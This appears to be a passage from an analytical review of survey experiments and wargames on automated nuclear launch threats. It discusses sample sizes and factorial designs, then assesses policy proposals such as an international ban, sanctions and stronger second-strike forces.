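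One advantage of the game over a survey is that players pay more attention. Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to players in an online version of the game and to survey respondents, then asked questions to check whether they had understood it. Among the players, 97.5 percent answered correctly, compared with 73 percent of the survey respondents. If 27 percent of the people in Study 1 had similarly failed to notice who controlled the launch, the effect among those who did notice would be about 17 points rather than 12.3. This is only an illustration, since the two scenarios were very different.

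Discussion also changes decisions. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal. A survey would simply have counted this player's answer. The written plans and notes also record teams' reasons for acting, which would help explain why MPs became more cautious without finding the threat more believable.

Some teams with a weakness in their command system wrote that they would let their weapons launch automatically, although this was not among the 16 actions. Some also wanted the neighbour to know about it. One plan was to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Schneider and colleagues give examples but don't say how many teams proposed this. The responses are some evidence against the view that nobody in charge would consider automation, but the evidence is weak because a player who hands a fictional arsenal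 to a computer gives up no real power. These teams also wanted automation to protect their ability to retaliate, not to take someone else's territory.

The main limitation of a wargame is its small sample. Players in a team influence each other, so each team counts as one observation. The 21 percent figure comes from about five teams out of 24, compared with none of the 24 teams that had neither the hacking tool nor the weakness. A simple test of that difference gives a p-value of almost exactly .05. If teams' estimates of the chance of nuclear use varied as much as individuals' do, a game would need about 780 teams to detect a six-point effect of automation reliably, or some 3,900 players in teams of five. Discussion might bring the estimates closer together and reduce that number, but the game would still need more players than a conference room can hold.

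The wargame also left out features of real crises. Teams made one move per scenario, and no opponent replied. Schneider and colleagues chose this design so that they could compare teams fairly. The countries were fictional, and no ally had made a promise like Article 5. Like survey answers, the teams' decisions had no real consequences.

No team faced an automated threat. A game about such threats could have a live Russian team decide whether to build the system and whether to lie about it, while a NATO team decides what to believe. Even 30 or 40 rounds would provide some evidence about r and b, which no survey of the target can do.

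### A better survey experiment

A new survey could separate the features that the British texts bundled together. In a factorial design, researchers vary several features independently, so that every combination appears. Four features with two versions each would produce 16 texts:

| Feature | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Putin | A computer |
| Override | Nobody can stop the launch after the decision | A duty officer can stop it |
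| Software that reads the sensors | Follows fixed rules | Uses AI |
| Intelligence | 30 percent sure that the arrangement is as Russia describes | 90 percent sure |

Each feature makes sense with either decision-maker. For example, Putin can receive a warning from an AI system, and an officer can refuse his order. The trigger, the number of public statements and the length of the text would be the same in every version.

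The number of respondents depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to find. To compare two groups, they need:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the effect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If s is 30 points and d is 6, the formula gives about 390 people per group, or 780 altogether. That total is enough even with 16 texts, because researchers can compare everyone who read about a computer with everyone who read about Putin, whatever else was in their texts. Each text would have only about 49 readers.

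A survey needs many more people to test for an interaction, which means that one feature changes the effect of another. If the computer adds 12 points when it uses AI and 6 when it follows fixed rules, the difference, 6 points, is the interaction. Estimating it involves four averages instead of two, each with its own sampling error, so the required number doubles to about 780 people for each of the four combinations.

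| What the researchers want to detect | People per group or combination | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A 6-point effect of one feature | 390 | 780 |
| A 6-point interaction between two features | 780 | 3,140 |
| A 6-point interaction among three features | 1,570 | 12,500 |

A sample of 3,140 is larger than Studies 1 and 2 combined, but quite possible on an online platform. It would be enough to test what happens when people doubt the claim. If automation that is known for certain adds 12.3 points, the mixing formula predicts an effect of 11.1 points when the agencies are 90 percent sure and 3.7 when they are 30 percent sure. That 7.4-point gap is larger than the 6 points the study could detect. If the effect were nearly as large at 30 percent as at 90, Schwartz and Horowitz would have good evidence that the mere possibility of a launch computer is enough to frighten people.

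The House of Commons has only 650 MPs, and this design would need nearly five times as many participants. Researchers would have to run it on citizens first and then give MPs the two or three texts that mattered most.

### Which policies the data support

Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO countries to use wargames to plan their response to an automated threat. The experiments support such planning, but they do not show which response would work. Automation made citizens expect a nuclear strike and seems to have made some MPs more hesitant. A government that had never thought about the problem would have to calm the public while it worked out whether Russia was lying.

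*Out of the Loop Again* proposes one response to nuclear threats in general, which is for the target's leaders to announce that they will not back down. Nobody has tested this response against automated threats. The announcement would also have to come before Putin switched on an automated system, since it might dissuade him from doing so but would not affect the system once it was running.

Schwartz and Horowitz also say that NATO countries should not automate their own launch decisions. The experiments support this a little, because automating threats brought only small and uncertain gains. But the main reasons are the dangers of malfunction, hacking and uncontrolled escalation, which would still be good reasons if automated threats had worked twice as well.

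The case for an international ban likewise rests mostly on the danger of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz want more of the nuclear powers to sign a legally binding agreement and write it into their domestic law. They concede that verifying it would be extremely hard, if not impossible, but argue that a formal promise would give countries more to lose by cheating. The experiments add to the case for a ban by suggesting that some leaders might see an advantage in automation, but they do not show that a treaty would stop those leaders. AI Frontiers argues for limiting weapons that shorten the time for human decisions, such as hypersonic missiles, rather than pursuing measures it considers symbolic.

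*Out of the Loop Again* suggests that publicising the drawbacks of these threats, such as rearmament by the target, could increase support for arms control. This works better for nuclear threats in general than for automation, because Study 1 found no significant extra backlash against the automated threat. Publicity about how well automated threats work might even lead people to want one for their own side, and *Out of the Loop Again* proposes an experiment to test this.

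The data do not directly support the proposal to threaten economic sanctions against any state caught developing such a system. The proposal also depends on intelligence agencies detecting the system, and the difficulty of doing so is what makes the original claim hard to believe. A state that wanted to bluff might welcome the sanctions, since they would suggest that its enemies took the system seriously.

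Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger second-strike forces the surest protection for nuclear-armed states. Horowitz also argues that a country has less reason to automate if it is confident its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. This is plausible for a system like Perimeter, but the country that might automate is the one that needs this confidence, and more British or American submarines would not give it to Russia. Stronger second-strike forces also would not address the threat in the experiments, in which Russia used the computer to hold on to Estonia rather than to survive a first strike.
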